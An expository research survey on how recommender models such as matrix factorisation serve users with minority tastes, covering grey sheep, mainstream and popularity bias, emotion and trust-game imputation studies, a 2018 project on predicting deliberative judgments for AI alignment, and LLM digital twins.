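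Training can also stop too early for people with unusual tastes if it ends when the average score peaks. *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) divided users into five equal groups by how much their chosen items overlapped with everyone else's. Recommendations for the most mainstream group were best after about 60 passes through the training data, while those for the least mainstream group kept improving for nearly 300. In the ten-user table, the minority's factor also takes about twice as long to learn if training starts from small random numbers and changes them in small steps, because the time needed to learn a factor is then roughly inversely proportional to its singular value.

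### Grey sheep

Researchers have long used the term "grey sheep" for users who neither agree nor disagree consistently with any group. Gras, Brun and Boyer (2017), in *Can Matrix Factorization Improve the Accuracy of Recommendations Provided to Grey Sheep Users?*, looked for them among 123,053 MovieLens users with at least 20 ratings each. They compared each user's ratings with the distribution of other people's ratings of the same films, and classed the 6% with the most improbable ratings as grey sheep. Matrix factorisation had a median RMSE of 1.18 stars for these users and 0.78 for the others. The median for all users was 0.80, so the overall figure does not reveal the larger errors for grey sheep. The grey sheep had given 103 ratings each on average, so they were not newcomers.

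Part of this gap follows from the definition, because shrinkage causes larger errors for people far from the average. A personal model may still predict their ratings better than the average does. In the earlier bell-curve example, someone two units from the average has a squared error of 4 under the mean baseline and 1.25 under the shrunken personal estimate. Gras and colleagues do not report how well the film averages predict the grey sheep's ratings, so it is unclear how much the group gained from matrix factorisation.

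### Mainstream-taste bias

Analytis and Hager (2023), in *Collaborative filtering algorithms are prone to mainstream-taste bias*, found the same pattern in five algorithms, including two kinds of matrix factorisation and a linear method inspired by autoencoders. They used film ratings from MovieLens, 2,513 people's ratings of face portraits, and 14,116 people's ratings of 100 jokes. Everyone in the last two data sets rated every item, so differences in the number of ratings could not explain the results there. They scored each algorithm by the share of item pairs it put in the same order as the user did, where guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the scores for FunkSVD, a form of matrix factorisation that became popular during the Netflix Prize.

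| Data | Average over users | Worst-served 1% | Best-served 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.650 | 0.435 | 0.814 |
| Faces | 0.707 | 0.449 | 0.802 |
| Jokes | 0.653 | 0.447 | 0.798 |

All five algorithms did worse than chance for the worst-served 1% of users on all three data sets. Some of those users were probably just unlucky, because each test used only a fifth of a person's ratings. A better sign that taste matters is how well it predicts an algorithm's accuracy for each user. For each user, Analytis and Hager calculated the average correlation between that person's ratings and everyone else's, and how widely those correlations varied. Together these explained 50% of the variation in FunkSVD's accuracy between users for films, 75% for faces and 67% for jokes. Features from earlier research, such as the user's average rating and number of ratings, explained only 12%, 24% and 1%.

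The spread of a person's correlations with other users helps to distinguish someone who shares tastes with a small group from someone who has no such group. A person with a low average correlation but a wide spread disagrees with most users and agrees closely with some, and the algorithms often predict such people's ratings fairly well. The algorithms do worst for people with a low average and a narrow spread, because there is no group from which to learn their tastes. Some of these people may just rate erratically, in which case no model could do much better.

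The size of the gap depends on how researchers define the mainstream. Pan and colleagues tested the variational autoencoder of Liang and colleagues with NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the items a person chose appear nearer the top of the recommended list. On MovieLens, the model scored 0.235 for the least mainstream fifth of users and 0.455 for the most mainstream fifth. On Amazon's CDs and vinyl, the scores were 0.110 and 0.160. But this definition of mainstream depends on how much a user's choices overlap with other people's, so it mixes users who have chosen few items with users who have unusual tastes. Li, Urbano and Hanjalic compared four definitions on MovieLens in *Mitigating Mainstream Bias in Recommendation via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2023) and found that a user could count as mainstream under one and unusual under another.

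### Popularity bias

Popularity bias is the tendency of recommenders to favour items that are already popular. It differs from mainstream-taste bias, which concerns people rather than items, but anyone who likes obscure things is likely to suffer from both. A popular film may deserve its high rank because more people like it. *Popularity-Opportunity Bias in Collaborative Filtering* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2021) therefore looked only at held-out items that each user had chosen. An unbiased recommender would not systematically rank the more popular of these higher.

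With matrix factorisation, an item's popularity correlated with its place in the user's list on all four data sets. The average correlation was 0.84 on MovieLens and between 0.54 and 0.68 on two product-review sites and Amazon's app store. One MovieLens film reached the top 100 for 94% of the users who had chosen it, while another reached it for none of the users who had chosen it.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that matrix factorisation produces this bias under two simplifying assumptions: the model fits its training data almost perfectly, and the links from which it infers a preference all have the same strength on average. The predicted score of an item that a user likes is then proportional to the number of people who have already chosen it. The proof applies to tables that record a choice as 1 and everything else as 0, which do not distinguish items people dislike from items they have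 never come across.

Correcting the bias can make recommendations less accurate. Zhu and colleagues added a bonus to the scores of less popular items, with a larger bonus when the model already expected the user to like the item. On MovieLens this lowered the correlation from 0.84 to 0.46, but the NDCG of the top 20 recommendations fell by 47%. On the other three data sets it fell by between 6% and 13%. These figures may exaggerate the harm, because a test on past choices counts an obscure item as a miss even if the user would have liked it but never found it.

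### Separate models for unusual users

Gras and colleagues found that training a model only on grey sheep, the users with unusual tastes, raised their median error (RMSE) from 1.18 to 1.27. Giving grey sheep more weight in a model of all users did not help either, and the best results came at or very near equal weights. Grey sheep do not form a group with a shared taste, so one grey sheep's ratings are little help in predicting another's.

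Gras and colleagues then trained a separate model for each of 300 grey sheep, using that person's ratings and those of the 1,500 ordinary users most similar to them. The median RMSE fell to 1.06, and 72% of the grey sheep got better predictions than before. A fifth of them ended up with errors below the median for ordinary users, so their ratings had contained a pattern that the shared model missed. For those whose predictions improved by less than 10%, the researchers tried up to 500 random sets of ordinary users. In 62% of these cases, they found a set that gave at least a 10% improvement, though with so many attempts some sets will work by luck. The method is also impractical for a large service, as they accept, because it needs a new model for every such user.

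Pan and colleagues built a version that needs less computation. Their system trains several autoencoders together and combines their predictions for each user, relying most on the autoencoders that best predict that user's held-out choices. During training, it gives more weight to users whose predictions are still improving. Compared with a single autoencoder, the score for the least mainstream fifth of users rose by 17% on MovieLens, 13% on the review site Yelp and 27% on Amazon's CDs. The score for the most mainstream fifth also rose, by 4%, 11% and 26%. The absolute gap between the two groups narrowed on MovieLens but widened on the other two. Pan and colleagues still count this as progress because they follow the philosopher John Rawls in judging a system by how well it serves the worst-off, and making mainstream users worse off would help nobody.

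### Giving some ratings more weight

Extra weight is most useful when the model has enough rank to represent the additional taste, as the ten-user table shows. A rank-1 model that counts the minority's squared errors more than four times as heavily as the majority's switches to the minority's factor and predicts 0 for everything the eight majority users like. At that rank, the weights only determine which group's tastes the model leaves out. With the nuclear-norm penalty of 4 and no limit on rank, doubling the minority's weight raises the predictions for their favourites from 0 to 1, the same as the majority's, without making the majority's predictions worse.

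In practice the gains have been small. Li and colleagues (2023) first trained an ordinary model, then retrained it with up to 80 times more weight on the users it had served worst. At this setting, NDCG rose by 3–5% for the worst-served fifth of users on four data sets and fell by 1–5% for the best-served fifth. Average accuracy barely changed on three data sets and fell by 2.5% on the fourth, which contained beer reviews. On MovieLens, the worst-served fifth's NDCG rose from 0.328 to 0.341, less than half the best-served fifth's original 0.739. Giving more weight to users who least resembled others worked less well, and on two data sets it made predictions slightly worse even for the worst-served fifth.

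How much the unusual users have rated also matters. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) reports that giving extra weight to very active users with niche tastes improved recommendations overall and reduced popularity bias. Their data was more useful than data from niche users who had rated little, even for predicting what other niche users would like. The formula 2√(mk) may explain why, since active users strengthen their group's factor much more.

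Liu and colleagues weight items instead of people. Their version of principal component analysis gives less popular items more weight, and it identified the likely fans of both popular and unpopular artists better than the standard method did. However, they estimate that its running time rises with the number of items to the power of 6.5, so it would take about 90 times as long to run on a catalogue twice the size.

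Users can sometimes change the weights themselves. Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 people and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others would see. The researchers then simulated a campaign on data from the book site Goodreads, using a language model as the recommender. When 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books also added niche books to their shelves, recommendations for the niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Such a campaign would harm a system meant to learn values, because its records would contain false information about what the majority likes.

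### More factors or more information

Another remedy is to increase the rank, which is the number of factors in the model. A model with one factor and no separate averages can put items in only two orders, one the reverse of the other. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, prove that the number of possible orders can grow exponentially with the number of factors. They tested matrix factorisation with 64 to 4,096 factors on films and songs, and found that the smaller models' recommendations were far more skewed towards popular items. Some pairs of models were almost equally accurate but recommended very different shares of the catalogue, so someone choosing by accuracy alone might pick the smaller one to save memory.

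The choice of rank also affects what a service learns later. Ohsaka and Togashi started with half of each user's data, recommended 50 items to each user, added the ones the user was known to like, and retrained the model. After several rounds, the higher-rank models had collected much more data about users and items. On the song data, the model with 64 factors kept collecting data about a small part of the catalogue. A standard test covers only the first round, when the difference was small.

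Sharma and Karypis found that adding factors made predictions worse for people who had rated few items. A penalty strong enough to prevent this can also erase a rare taste, as it does in the ten-user table. A person with few ratings and a rare taste may need a model that uses other information.

Li, Urbano and Hanjalic (2021), in *Leave No User Behind*, began with an existing neural network that predicts ratings from the text of a user's and an item's reviews. Its root-mean-square error on Amazon's videos was 0.97 stars, against 1.16 for matrix factorisation, and the users whom matrix factorisation had served worst gained the most. The comparison favours the neural network, though, because the researchers tuned the settings for it and reused them for matrix factorisation.

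Li and colleagues then added autoencoders that reconstruct the reviews from the network's short description of each user and item. They wanted to keep the network from discarding details that make a person unusual but rarely help to predict ratings. This reduced the error for the middle 80% of users, by about 0.026 stars on the video data. For the worst-served 10%, the error rose by 0.031 stars, and it also rose significantly on the other two data sets. Li and colleagues describe these users as hard to satisfy anyway. Some may rate erratically, but the group probably also includes the people with the rarest tastes, whom the method was meant to help.

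### Demographic minorities and taste minorities

*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) cites studies that found recommenders serve users unequally by language, gender and age as well as by taste. But people in a demographic minority do not necessarily have unusual tastes, and someone who belongs to every majority group can have very rare ones. This matters for remedies because a service may know its users' ages or genders but has no label for an unusual taste.

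Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, studied remedies for demographic groups by adding a term to the matrix factorisation loss that penalises differences between the errors for women and for men. One version, value unfairness, calculates the difference between the model's average overestimate of women's ratings and its average overestimate of men's ratings for each item, then averages the size of that difference over all items. It is large when the model rates an item too low for one gender and too high for the other.

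The first test used simulated ratings of university courses. Women who enjoyed science made up 10% of the students and women who did not made up 40%, with the proportions reversed for men. The kinds of course that students were likely to rate also depended on their group. Adding the fairness term cut value unfairness from 0.65 to 0.25 and squared error from 0.32 to 0.13, so it did not reduce accuracy in this case.

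On real MovieLens data the effect was much smaller. Yao and Huang chose five genres that men and women rate differently or in different numbers, but women's and men's average ratings differed by at most 0.21 stars in any of them. The fairness term lowered value unfairness from 0.234 to 0.223 and left the error almost unchanged.

Because the term compares averages for whole groups, it can miss a minority within a group. Suppose the model overestimates a physics course by 0.25 points for the 80% of women who do not enjoy science, and underestimates it by a full point for the 20% who do. These errors cancel, so if the model's average error for men is also zero, the course adds nothing to value unfairness, even though the women who would most enjoy it are the least likely to see it recommended.

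## Emotions and money-sharing choices recovered from a tenth of the answers

Film ratings cannot show how well a model predicts the answers people chose not to give. Psychologists can avoid this problem by having everyone answer every question and then hiding some answers at random. Jolly and colleagues did this with emotions. Stopping to report a feeling can change it, so they wanted to ask people less often and fill in the rest using other people's answers. They took complete data, hid between 10% and 90% of it, and compared the predictions with the hidden answers.

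### Three complete tables

For the first data set, 316 people recruited online each rated how strongly 112 pictures made them feel one emotion, such as joy or disgust, on a 100-point scale. There were six emotions, so the data form six tables of about 53 people each. For the second, 203 people watched videos of storytellers describing emotional events in their own lives, and moved a slider to show how positive or negative they felt. The software recorded the slider's position every second, so each second counts as an item. There were eight videos, with 28 to 46 viewers each. For the third, 60 students in the Netherlands each made 76 choices in a trust game about how much money to return to an investor.

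People agreed most about the pictures, where the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.72. It was 0.34 for the trust game and 0.20 for the videos. The pictures came from standard collections that psychologists had built to produce similar reactions in most people.

These correlations suggest how much a personal model could add. Suppose that each person's answers are the sum of a part that everyone shares and an individual part, and that everyone's answers vary equally. The correlation between two people is then the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part, which leaves an individual part of 28% for pictures, 66% for the trust game and 80% for videos. Some of the individual part is noise, which no model can predict, so a personal model might not help even where people disagree.

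Jolly and colleagues compared the mean baseline with three other methods:

- Matrix factorisation, with separate terms for each person's and each item's average, and with no negative numbers allowed in the vectors.
- Nearest neighbours, which finds up to ten people whose visible answers correlate best with the user's and averages their answers, giving the most similar people the most weight.
- Multiple imputation, a standard statistical method that first fills each gap with the item's average and then repeatedly predicts each item from all the others by linear regression.

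They divided each person's RMSE by the range of the scale and averaged the results over people. Below, a point is 1% of the scale.

### The gain grows with disagreement

| | Pictures | Trust game | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between two people | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Matrix factorisation against the mean | 1.5 points better with 10% visible, 2.0 worse with 90% | 3–4 points better | 10–13 points better |
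| Nearest neighbours against the mean | 2.8 points worse with 10% visible, 1.0 better with 90% | worse below 30% visible, 1.6–2 points better from 60% | 2.5–5.7 points better, but only from 30% visible |
| Multiple imputation against the mean | worse | no better | better, but failed with 10% visible |

Factorisation helped most where people disagreed most, as Jolly and colleagues had predicted. But there were only three data sets, and they differ in other ways that could affect the result.

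For pictures, factorisation went from slightly better than the mean to slightly worse as more ratings became visible, even though more data should help a personal model. This is probably because the model had no penalty, so it could easily fit noise as if it were taste where people mostly agreed. Jolly and colleagues say they had too little data to both tune such settings and test the models.

Nearest neighbours did badly on sparse data because it compares people directly, on the items they both answered. If 10% of each person's answers are visible, two people share only about 1% of the items. That is about one picture out of 112 or less than one choice out of 76, and a correlation needs at least two. With 60% visible, two people share about 27 choices, which is when the method began to beat the mean in the trust game. Factorisation can connect two people through the answers of others, so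 they don't need to have answered the same questions.

### How much of the gain is personal taste

The mean baseline in these tests predicts the average answer to each item, while factorisation also includes the user bias b_u. Jolly and colleagues do not report the stricter baseline that adds this bias to the average, so it is unclear how much of factorisation's gain came from the factors. Their nearest-neighbour method also lacks the bias term because it averages other people's raw answers, which may be one reason it did worse.

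The videos have a further problem because people's feelings usually change little from one second to the next, and the hidden seconds were scattered at random among the visible ones. Even with only 10% of ratings visible, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 seconds closest to a hidden second is visible. A model can therefore predict many of the hidden ratings from the same person's ratings a few seconds earlier or later. The comparison does not include a good control for this, such as drawing a line between each person's visible ratings without using anyone else's data.

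In one version, the researchers deliberately used this continuity by spreading each visible rating over a 5-second window before training the model. With 10% of ratings visible, this fills about 41% of the table (1 − 0.9⁵). Factorisation was then 15 to 20 points better than the mean, compared with 10 to 13 without the window. Multiple imputation can also predict one second from the seconds around it, and the researchers think this is why it did well on the videos. Film ratings and moral judgments don't form a continuous series in time, so the gain on the videos is probably larger than a similar model would achieve for values.

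### Two figures to correct

The paper's most striking result is an error of about 7% on the videos, but the paper is inconsistent about how much data this took. The results section reports 7.1% with half of the ratings visible and a 5-second window, while the discussion reports "as little as 7% error" with only a tenth visible. The other results fit the first account. With a tenth of the ratings visible, the mean had an error of about 30%, and factorisation with the window was 15 to 20 points better, so its error should have been 10–15%. The discussion also says factorisation was 3.5 times better than the mean, but that ratio uses the mean's 25% error with much more of the data visible.

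The second figure comes from a comparison with the Netflix Prize. Jolly and colleagues put the error of the best Netflix entries at about 17% of the scale, similar to their own results. They divided the error in stars by 5, but their own formula divides by the highest possible rating minus the lowest, which is 4 on a scale from one to five stars. Dividing by 4 raises the Netflix error to about 21%. Even the mean baseline in the trust game had a lower error, 15%, when most choices were visible. But these percentages also depend on how much of each scale people use, so they don't show that the average person's choice is a better guide to money-sharing than the winning Netflix model was to film ratings.

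Improvement over the mean baseline is a better comparison. The Netflix winners' error was 19% lower than that of the film averages. Factorisation reduced the error by about a fifth to a quarter in the trust game and by a third to a half on the videos, though the video figure has the problem described above.

### Using the method without complete data

The same laboratory had already used factorisation on data that really were sparse. In *Endogenous variation in ventromedial prefrontal cortex state dynamics during naturalistic viewing*, Chang, Jolly and colleagues (2021) showed 188 people a 45-minute television drama. They paused it about 12 times for each viewer, at different moments, to ask about 16 emotions. Each viewer rated each emotion about 11 times, and the model estimated the ratings for the other 2,690 or so seconds.

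Only about 0.4% of each table was filled, far less than the 10% in the sparsest test by Jolly and colleagues. Chang and colleagues spread each rating over 60 seconds, which filled roughly a quarter of each table. In the later tests on videos, a window that long helped when 10% of the ratings were visible but made factorisation worse when 90% were. Nobody had rated the whole episode second by second, so the individual predictions could not be checked. The main analysis averaged the predictions over viewers, and an average is much easier to predict than any one viewer's feelings.

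Jolly and colleagues suggest first collecting complete answers from a small pilot group to estimate how accurate the predictions will be. Their free toolbox, cosanlab's *Neighbors*, can run the same test on other data by hiding some answers and predicting them.

### Four ways to repay trust

The trust game data set is closer to value learning than the other two, because the players' choices reflect what they think they owe another person. It comes from *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making* (van Baar, Chang and Sanfey, 2019). An investor has 10 tokens, which are worth real money, and sends some of them to the participant. The experimenter multiplies the tokens sent, and the participant decides how many to give back. The investor believes the multiplier is always 4, but the participant knows it is 2 in a quarter of the rounds and 6 in another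 quarter.

Van Baar and colleagues sorted 57 participants into four types. The table shows what each type would in theory return if the investor sent all 10 tokens.

| Type | People | Multiplier 2 | Multiplier 4 | Multiplier 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity-averse: splits the money equally | 24 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Morally opportunistic: follows whichever rule is cheaper | 21 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Greedy: keeps everything | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
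| Guilt-averse: returns what the investor expects | 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The investor expects 20 tokens back, which is half of 40. When the multiplier is 2, a guilt-averse person meets that expectation by giving up everything. When the multiplier is 4, three of the types make the same choice for different reasons. A model trained only on rounds with a multiplier of 4 could predict all three types' choices perfectly and still be unable to predict what they would do when the multiplier changed.

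To assign the types, van Baar and colleagues assumed that each participant chooses the return that maximises

U = Θ·π − (1 − Θ)·min(guilt + Φ, inequity − Φ)

π is the share of the multiplied tokens that the participant keeps. Guilt grows with the square of the gap between the return and what the investor expects, and inequity grows with the square of the distance from an equal split. Θ measures greed. When Φ is zero, the person follows whichever moral rule costs less, which produces opportunism. A negative Φ favours guilt aversion and a positive Φ favours inequity aversion. When Θ and Φ were fitted to most of a person's choices, they explained 86% of the variation in the rest, on average. But fitting them requires a theory of what people might care about in this game, whereas factorisation needs only the table of choices.

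The rare types seem to recur across samples. van Baar, Klaassen and colleagues (2020), in *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population*, compared three groups of participants and found broadly the same mix, with inequity aversion and opportunism much more common than the other two types. In one group, 94 people played the game with two different sets of multipliers. Their Θ values correlated at 0.95 between the two versions, and their Φ values at 0.66. People's own explanations of their choices also mostly matched their types. For example, guilt-averse players put more weight on the investor's expectations than greedy or inequity-averse players did.

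### What happened to the rare types

Jolly and colleagues did not give any of their models a person's type. With 10% of choices visible, or about eight per person, factorisation had an error of 10% to 16%, depending on the type, and the mean had one of 14% to 24%. Factorisation had a lower error than the mean for all four types, whatever share of the choices was visible, by 3 to 14 points.

The mean and nearest neighbours both did poorly for the greedy and guilt-averse types, which had fewer than ten members each. Jolly and colleagues blame unreliable similarity scores for the failure of nearest neighbours. The number of neighbours is probably also a cause. If there are only five guilt-averse people, each has four others of the same type, so if the method finds ten neighbours, at least six follow a different rule.

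This is encouraging for minorities, but some of factorisation's success may have come from the user bias. Suppose all 57 people follow their type's rule exactly, returns are proportional to the investment, and investments are spread evenly from 1 to 10 tokens. Using the average choice to predict a greedy person's choices then gives an error of 10.7 tokens (RMSE). Adjusting for the greedy person's low average, as the user bias does, cuts this to 5.5 without any factors. The average choice predicts every other type with much less error, so the 14-point improvement was probably in predictions for greedy people.

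Guilt-averse people are a harder test, because the same adjustment lowers their error only from 3.4 tokens to 2.9. They differ from opportunists in how they act when the multiplier is 2. If 10% of choices are visible, there is a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that none of the other four guilt-averse people's choices in a given round is visible. The model can still learn from other rounds with the same multiplier, which differ only in the size of the investment. A survey of unrelated moral questions would have fewer such near-repetitions, so a group of five would be harder to learn about.

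Jolly and colleagues also gave the model as many factors as the smaller side of the table allowed, which was 60 for the trust game, and set every penalty to zero. Using few factors or a strong penalty can erase a small group's tastes, so the result does not show that a model with either limit would do as well on the rare types.

The simplified game suggests it might not. If the model has the average choice in each round and one factor, that factor mostly separates greedy people from everyone else. Greedy people are few, but their choices differ so much from the others' that they account for most of the variation. The factor reduces the prediction error for greedy people from 10.7 tokens to 0.7, but for guilt-averse people only from 3.4 to 3.2. A second factor reduces the guilt-averse error to about 1.5. Real choices are noisier, and someone choosing the number of factors by total error might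 stop at one, because the second factor reduces that error much less than the first.

Jolly and colleagues warn that on other data the results could depend heavily on group sizes, and that predictions may fail if some groups leave more questions unanswered than others. Their test hid the same share of everyone's choices on average. Outside the laboratory, people with unusual values may answer less often, for instance because they stop using a service that serves them badly. A small group would then also have the least data per person.

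## Judgments after reflection: a 2018 attempt for AI alignment

The ratings and choices in the earlier cases took people seconds, but someone's first reaction can differ from what they would conclude after research and discussion. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a student looking for video lectures. A lecture may seem useful at first glance but turn out to be full of errors when someone checks its sources. A recommender trained on clicks and likes learns mostly from these first impressions.

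Their interest came from AI alignment. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a talk about the project, Evans describes an agent that takes whichever action a person would approve of most after, say, five days of thought. The idea comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Nobody can spend five days on every action, so the agent has to predict the person's judgment. Signals such as snap reactions or advertising revenue would be easier to train on, and might work well at first because they correlate with considered judgment. Evans expected the two to diverge as the system got better at optimising the easier signal.

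Ought, the research organisation that ran the project with Evans's group at Oxford, describes a second motive on its page *Predicting Slow Judgments*. It hoped to train fast models to imitate careful human judgment, with the humans getting more help over time. Predicting what an unaided person would conclude after long thought resembles the first step of that process.

Considered judgments are hard to collect because a single one might take five hours. Evans and Ought wanted to collect a few and predict the rest from data that is easier to gather, namely the person's own quick answers and other people's answers. For example, Alice's guess about a politician's claim after 20 seconds is evidence of what she would think after days of research, and so is Bob's guess. This adds time as a third dimension to the table of ratings, with the fewest entries for the slowest judgments.

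### Fermi estimates and political fact-checks

Evans and colleagues built two tasks. In the first, people made Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from general knowledge, to judge claims such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They could not look anything up. In the second, they judged whether a political statement was true and could search the web. The correct answers came from the fact-checking site Politifact. All answers were probabilities from 0 to 1.

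Each person answered each question three times. For Fermi questions, the fast answer was due after 15 seconds, the medium answer after another 60 and the slow answer after another 180. For political statements, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, so no one had more than eight minutes in total to reach a slow answer.

The Fermi task had 619 users and 2,379 questions, and the Politifact task had 594 users and 1,769 statements. The median user answered five questions in each task, which is very little for collaborative filtering. Two people who each answered five random Fermi questions would have about a 1% chance of having any in common. Fermi questions had about three slow answers each on average, and political statements had about two.

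Ordinary matrix factorisation needs a two-dimensional table, so the researchers treated each user-time pair as a separate user. Alice after 15 seconds and Alice after four minutes became two unrelated rows. This discarded the fact that both rows belonged to one person, so the model had to learn their similarity from a handful of answers.

They compared factorisation with several other methods. One was a regression that pools everybody's answers to a question, ignoring who gave them, and in effect predicts the mean answer at each time. Another was neural collaborative filtering, which replaces factorisation's inner product with a neural network. To imitate a cheap data set, they also hid most of the slow answers during training. The "heavy" version removed the slow answer for 97% of question-user pairs and the medium answer for 90%.

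The table gives the mean squared error in predicting slow answers.

| Method | Fermi, unmasked | Fermi, heavy | Politifact, unmasked | Politifact, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression that ignores the user | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
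| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Average answer, given the truth | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

On the unmasked Fermi data, factorisation's error was 26% lower than that of always answering 50%, but the regression's was 29% lower, so knowing who was answering gave no visible advantage. On Politifact the two methods performed almost equally, and both were only about 10% better than always answering 50%.

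Factorisation did slightly better on the heavily masked Fermi data, but it is unlikely to have done so by learning how individuals differ. Someone who answered five questions had an 86% chance (0.97⁵) of having no slow answers left in the training data. That person's row for slow answers was then empty, so the model could do little more than predict the average for the question.

The last row of the table is for a model that was given the correct answer and made its prediction based on how people respond on average to true or false statements. On Politifact it beat every other method, so knowing whether a statement was true was more useful for predicting responses than all the answers users had given.

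These results are weak evidence about the project's main idea, that a person's quick answer predicts the same person's slow one. To avoid contaminating the test, the researchers removed the user's medium answer to each test question from the training data, and in 80% of cases the fast answer too, so the models usually had to predict the slow answer without that person's quicker answers to the same question.

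### Why the models could not tell people apart

Evans and colleagues acknowledged that their data set had failed, and they attributed the failure partly to the users. They ranked users by accuracy on a random half of the data, then checked the same users' accuracy on the other half. The top two-thirds might have been equally accurate, with the differences in their scores due only to luck. They concluded that they could not distinguish variation between users from noise, so the algorithms had no reliable similarities to use.

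They also blamed the lack of information in the answers. People rarely leaned toward the wrong answer, so their slow answers to true statements generally fell between 60% and 100%. But the errors in the table suggest a wider spread. An error of 0.111 for the average answer given the truth means that individual answers typically differed from that average by 33 percentage points. With five answers from the median user, nobody could tell how much of this variation came from the person, the question or chance.

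A deeper problem for value learning is that both tasks have true answers. If two people disagree about the weight of a blue whale, at least one is wrong, and more thought should bring them closer. Any stable differences that remain are mostly differences in knowledge. If they disagree about whether it is wrong to eat whales, they could think for five days, learn all the same facts and end up further apart. A model can predict people's considered answers about facts by working out the truth, but that shortcut may not exist for values. The lack of personal differences in these tasks is therefore no reason to expect people's moral judgments to converge too.

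The team knew this. Evans said in his talk that the real target was judgments that depend on preferences. The team started a third task, in which researchers rated machine-learning papers by how useful the papers were to their own work, but too few volunteered.

### Quick guesses where there is no right answer

Film ratings have since provided a test of quick guesses about something subjective. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used MovieLens members' answers to a homepage question about how they would rate films they had not seen. In 551 cases, from 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later.

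| Prediction | Correlation with later rating | Average error in stars |
|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Best combination of models | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Member and film averages | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Film average | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Compared with using the film's average rating, factorisation reduced error by 15% and the member's own guess reduced it by 29%. Adding the guess to all the models' other data cut squared error by a further 26%. Members' earlier guesses about other films could not replace their guess about the film in question, so people seem to know something specific about each film that their past ratings do not reveal, such as their reaction to its trailer.

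The advantage has limits. In predicting which of two films a member would prefer, members' own guesses were right 72% of the time and the trained models 64% to 67%, a difference that could be chance. Members also left 98.8% of the prompts unanswered, and only about 2% of their guesses led to a rating that the study could use, mostly for films they had presumably chosen to watch. Watching a film is also a new experience, which differs from thinking longer about the same question. Still, the result supports the part of the 2018 project that the project's own data could hardly test.

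### Agreeing and disagreeing about politics

In *Agree or Disagree*, Wojatzki, Zesch and colleagues (2018) studied opinions more directly by asking 230 people whether they agreed with statements about 16 controversial issues, including gun rights, same-sex marriage and vaccination. They collected 101,133 judgments on 2,243 statements.

| Prediction for one person and one statement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
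| Always "agree" | 71% |
| What most other people answered | 74% |
| What this person answers most often | 75% |
| Person's answer to the most similar statement, judged from the text | 73% |
| Person's answer to the most similar statement, judged from everyone's answers | 76% |
| Answer of the most similar other person | 85% |

According to the paper's summary, its best predictions for individuals were only slightly better than a majority baseline. That is true of the methods that used the text of the statements, though even these did slightly worse than predicting the answer most other people gave. Copying the most similar person's answer was 11 points better than the majority answer, but it works only for statements that other people have already judged.

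Copying also needed plenty of data to succeed. Participants judged more than 400 statements each, which filled about a fifth of the table. Five agree-or-disagree answers per person allow only 32 possible patterns, so even if all 230 people had judged the same five statements, about seven would share each pattern on average, and the method could not choose among them.

Wojatzki and colleagues do not break accuracy down by person. But the majority baseline is wrong only when someone disagreed with most others about a statement, so it is necessarily least accurate for the people who hold minority opinions most often. Predicting the opinion of the whole group was much easier than predicting individual opinions. A neural network that compared the wording of statements predicted the balance of agreement with a correlation of 0.74, but the same network was of little use for individuals.

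### Language models that answer for individuals

Large language models have revived the effort because they can process new questions and have already learned a great deal about which opinions tend to occur together. Researchers create a person's "digital twin" by giving a model that person's earlier answers and asking it to respond as the person would. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) supplied a widely used data set of about 2,000 Americans who each answered over 500 questions. When they answered some of the questions again, they reproduced their earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. The twins reached 71.7%, or 88% of that figure, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026).

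Dividing by people's own consistency accounts for the noise ceiling, but it can make a model seem more tailored to individuals than it is. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a project whose agents, built from interviews, scored 0.83 on this measure for a general social survey, or 0.86 with survey answers added. A version given only each person's demographic details scored 0.74, so most of the score came from information that many people share.

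Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 sample to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and compared their answers with those of their digital twins. Accuracy here is one minus the average error as a share of the scale.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
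|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Hundreds of answers improved accuracy by 0.002 over demographics, which is not statistically significant. They helped somewhat more in predicting which people would score higher than others.

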